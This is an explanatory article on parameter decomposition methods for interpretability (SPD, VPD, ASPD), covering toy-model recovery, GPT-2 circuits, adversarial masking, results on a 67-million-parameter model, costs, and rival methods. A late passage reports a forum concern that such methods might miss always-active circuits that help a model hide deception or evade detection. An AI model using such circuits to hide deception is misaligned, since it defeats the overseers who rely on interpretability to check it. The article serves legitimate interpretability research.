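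The dispute also shows that the researchers used the phrase "known ground truth" loosely. Even for the five-feature model, Braun and colleagues called the columns only "reasonable candidates" for the mechanisms, and nobody had settled on an answer for the output matrix before SPD supplied one. SPD's result for that matrix shouldn't count as a successful recovery, because there was no independent answer to check it against. It is a finding about the network, supported by the overlap argument.

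In larger models, Bushnaq and colleagues propose looking for the few mechanisms that researchers can still specify beforehand. For example, the matrix that turns words into activations should have one mechanism per vocabulary item. Researchers could also insert an identity matrix into a language model and check that SPD returns it as a single high-rank component.

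## Moving to language models and testing the objections about scale

Bushnaq and colleagues had proposed three checks for language models: whether a method splits the embedding matrix (which turns words into activations) into one mechanism per vocabulary item, whether it recovers a planted identity matrix, and whether interference could explain its reconstruction error. The first two have definite answers, but a method could pass both and still fail on the matrices in between.

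The third check covers the whole model but is hard to apply. In a model whose activations have 768 dimensions, random directions typically overlap by about 0.04. Calculating an expected error from that requires knowing how many features are present at once and how much the later layers amplify the overlaps. When Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model in May 2026, they left out the embedding matrix, and their paper describes no planted identity matrix. They relied on weaker evidence, such as how well the chosen parts reproduce the model's output and whether the inputs that need a given part have anything in common.

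### Two sentences of GPT-2

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith had taken an intermediate step by adding a small attention layer in front of SPD's importance networks. These networks processed one position at a time, and the new layer gave them information about the other tokens and their order. Christensen and Smith first tried this on a two-layer transformer that has attention but no neurons. Each training sequence contains a special token twice, once at a random place and once at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed the special token's first appearance. Transformers solve this in two steps, with a circuit called an induction head. First, the token after the first special token attends to it and stores the information that it came after a special token. The final special token then attends to this token and copies it.

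SPD recovered this circuit. Five of the six matrices used a single subcomponent each, which was important mainly at the expected positions. The sixth, the second layer's value matrix, used 11. Christensen and Smith attribute this to the matrix having to distinguish 128 possible tokens, but nobody had predicted that number of subcomponents. The decomposed model's first-layer attention also differed noticeably from the original's, although the outputs matched.

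On GPT-2 small, they decomposed the model's behaviour on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Most of the network is idle on so little data, and training could form a new, smaller circuit in the idle weights. To prevent this, they masked a random subset of the layers at a time, so that the decomposed layers also had to work alongside the original ones. They found 96 active subcomponents. In the first layer's MLP, the part of the layer that contains the neurons, two were active only on pieces of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Removing the directions of either player's subcomponents from the original GPT-2 sharply lowered the probability of that player's sport and had little effect on the other sentence.

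So SPD can find an editable direction in a real language model. But when SPD has only two sentences to separate, a part that responds to golf looks the same as one that responds to the word "Woods". Christensen and Smith checked the edits on 100 synthetic facts, but they didn't show that SPD could decompose GPT-2's behaviour on ordinary text.

### Why random masks were not enough

SPD checks that a subcomponent is unimportant by leaving a random fraction of it in place. When Braun and colleagues tried this on language models, the decompositions worked under random masks, but carefully chosen masks could make the output worse than random guessing. To see how this can happen, suppose 1,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Under random masks the shifts mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.09. A mask that removes only the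 downward shifts changes the output by 5.

VPD therefore adds a second reconstruction loss. It uses gradient ascent to find the masks that cause the most error, and training then reduces the error under those masks. The search would be too strict if it could choose new masks for every input. In superposition, even a correct set of idle parts causes small errors that normally cancel, and such a search could always make these errors add up. For evaluation, Braun and colleagues use the same masks for a whole batch of texts. Interference varies from text to text, so shared masks can amplify little of it, but they can still reveal a flaw that recurs.

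The other main addition is a penalty on how often the model uses a subcomponent. Braun and colleagues had noticed subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the activations pointed along the direction they read and another when the activations pointed the opposite way. SPD's minimality loss gives no reason to separate such jobs, because one subcomponent used on 16,384 positions costs the same as two used on 8,192 each. The new penalty is

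(1/*N*) Σ |g|^p × log₂(1 + *n*),

where the sum runs over all subcomponents and positions, *N* is the number of positions in the batch, and *n* is the sum of |g|^p for that subcomponent over the batch. If every importance is 0 or 1, *n* simply counts the positions that use it. The logarithm is then about 14 for the single subcomponent and 13 for each of the two, so separating the jobs lowers this penalty by about 7%.

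### The princess and her crown

The sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows how much the choice of masks matters. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction, first without random or adversarial masks, and found that six were enough. Four carry the female gender of "princess" to the next position, and the other two respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The probability of "her" rises to 0.895 when every other subcomponent is deleted and to 0.969 under random masks. It drops below 0.0005 under adversarial masks, which put back a damaging combination of the deleted subcomponents.

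The six subcomponents can produce "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the network that would predict something else. The rise above 0.586 had already suggested that the small circuit was not behaving like the model. Repeating the search with adversarial masks gave 150 subcomponents. Adversarial masks lower the probability for this larger set only to 0.443, but with the 150 alone it is 1.000, so this set doesn't match the model either. Braun and colleagues say it still misses some of the relevant computation. They also argue that much of the earlier work on circuits has the same problem, because many methods choose a small set of components that preserves an output without testing it against damaging combinations of the other components.

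### Results on 67 million parameters

VPD decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices of the four-layer model, which hold 28 million of its 67 million parameters. Braun and colleagues started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed live, with an average importance above one millionth. The model needs an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. That is about nine per matrix, compared with a possible rank of up to 768.

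| Subcomponents left in place | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last column shows the point in its original training at which the model first performed this well. This measure is harsh because loss falls slowly late in training, so a rise of only 0.01 lowers the score by 18%. But the 26.9% overstates how well the short description performs, because random masks leave on average half of every wholly unimportant subcomponent in place. The 205 subcomponents that matter recover only 11.8% by themselves. The original model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, while the model with 205 subcomponents is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 19.

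Adversarial masks do far more damage. The divergence from the original model's predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so the supposedly unimportant parts can make the model put high probability on wrong tokens. Braun and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because of interference. They don't have a fully satisfying answer to how much is enough.

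They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. VPD increased the loss less at a given sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. But these transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output, while VPD was trained to preserve the model's final predictions. When Braun and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's clear advantage disappeared. The best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2 in the setting they were trained for, compared with about 0.4 for VPD.

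VPD was more stable than the transcoders. The researchers trained some transcoders on the original model's activations and others on activations that already contained earlier transcoders' errors. When tested with those errors included, the first group raised the loss by about 3, while VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42. This suggests that the transcoders had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which makes them worse accounts of the original layers.

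Editing the model is another test. Braun and colleagues changed the direction that one subcomponent writes to, to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects, and the researchers call their example cherry-picked. In a hackathon project on the same decomposition, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, training only the one subcomponent whose label mentioned German and nothing else improved performance. Both results are encouraging, but they are anecdotes about subcomponents that people selected because their labels looked right.

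### Cost and tuning

APD's developers themselves raised the objection about memory and computation. SPD's rank-one pieces largely solved the memory problem, but decomposition still takes a lot of computation. VPD replaces SPD's many small importance networks with one transformer that reads the activations of every layer at every position. Based on the dimensions Braun and colleagues give, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. It was trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the language model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training this transformer alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model.

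Some of VPD's changes reduce the compute needed. SPD's layerwise loss required a separate run for each matrix, whereas VPD masks a random selection of matrices in a single run. The adversarial search keeps its masks from one training step to the next and improves them three times per step, which takes less compute than restarting the search at each step. Braun and colleagues also suggest decomposing a model's behaviour on only a narrow set of texts. But they expect larger models to need larger importance networks, and they don't estimate how much compute it would take to decompose a frontier model.

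Apollo Research had judged APD too sensitive to its settings to use on large models, where nobody can check the result against a known answer. VPD no longer requires anyone to guess how many parts an input needs, but its developers list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model. The weight on importance minimality and the two learning rates need the most adjustment. The developers advise monitoring the error under fresh adversarial masks and the number of subcomponents used at each position. They also recommend starting with more subcomponents than the model needs, since a sharp drop in average importance usually separates the used ones from the rest.

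This lets researchers reject bad runs, but it doesn't identify a single right setting. A lower weight on minimality generally improves reconstruction but uses more parts, and researchers still have to decide which trade-off to accept.

### Whether real networks have separable mechanisms

APD's developers left open whether real networks' mechanisms add together in the weights. The VPD paper also notes that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. The best evidence that they do is the capacity test, in which Braun and colleagues ran VPD four times with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents available. VPD used about the same number each time, and sparsity and reconstruction quality also stayed about the same. If the subcomponents were arbitrary slices of the weights, one would expect VPD to use more of them when more were available.

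A second version of the test is less convincing. Braun and colleagues measured the share of parts from a small decomposition that had at least two close matches in a large one, which would suggest splitting. The share was 57% for transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But a part with no match also counts as unsplit, and VPD's subcomponents often lack a match even between runs of the same size.

The number of parts VPD finds is much more consistent between runs than the parts themselves. The researchers repeated the decomposition from five random seeds and compared the direction each subcomponent writes to with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48, compared with 0.13 for untrained subcomponents, 0.44 for transcoders trained on final predictions, and 0.81 for transcoders trained on layer outputs.

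Braun and colleagues suggest that a network may have a space of equally faithful decompositions, though imperfect optimisation could also explain the disagreement. Either way, SPD's cosine similarities of 1.000 on the toy models haven't carried over, and one run's subcomponents aren't necessarily the model's unique mechanisms.

### Circuits in use on every token

A commenter on the forum post that announced VPD worried that the method relies on parts that matter on only a few tokens, while the most important circuits may be useful on many. The commenter's examples were circuits that help a deceptive character avoid detection or steer a story towards a chosen outcome. These might be active on one token in ten thousand during pretraining, but much more often after post-training if they were driving dangerous deception.

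One of VPD's developers replied that the method can find parts that are used almost constantly. In the four-layer model, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent direct attention to the previous token, and they are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Braun and colleagues found that removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens across several heads. The developer conceded that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all of them were active at every position. If they were active often but not always together, separating them should lower the training loss, so whether VPD separated them would depend on how well the optimisation worked.

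The reply shows that VPD can represent a circuit that is always active, but telling several such circuits apart remains difficult. VPD could find the space they share without finding which direction belongs to which circuit, as with the identity matrix in the small toy model. The frequency penalty wouldn't help, because each piece would be active as often as the whole.

### Beyond 67 million parameters

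In the same post, VPD's developers called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". In their paper, Braun and colleagues are more cautious. They describe 67 million parameters as still small, want better adversarial searches and importance networks, and expect larger models to expose unforeseen problems.

A test from September 2026 supports the caution. *Weights Read and Write Features* reports results for VPD on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A language model was given five texts, four of which activated the same component, and had to pick the one that didn't. With VPD's components, it succeeded 37% of the time for GPT-2, 20% for Gemma and 22% for Qwen, where chance is 20%. With components from the paper's own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), the figures were 68%, 62% and 57%.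 VPD also did no better than chance at choosing which components to remove to change one feature without changing others.

The developers of a rival method ran this comparison, and they used the same VPD loss weights on all three models, although VPD's instructions say to retune them. They tried adjusting the sparsity automatically and ignoring weakly important components, but neither changed the conclusion. The result shows that VPD's published settings don't transfer to these larger models, but it leaves open whether careful tuning would fix that.

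ASPD avoids part of the difficulty by learning from the output of the matrix it decomposes, so the training signal needn't pass through all the later layers. It also ties each component to a feature in the activations. But it doesn't require the components to add up to the original weights or to tolerate partial ablation, and the argument against feature splitting depends on both requirements. In that respect ASPD is closer to a transcoder, which the paper shows to be a special case of its framework. Its decomposition of Qwen-3-8B covers only one matrix. GPT-2 small is the only model in which it decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices, 72 in total.
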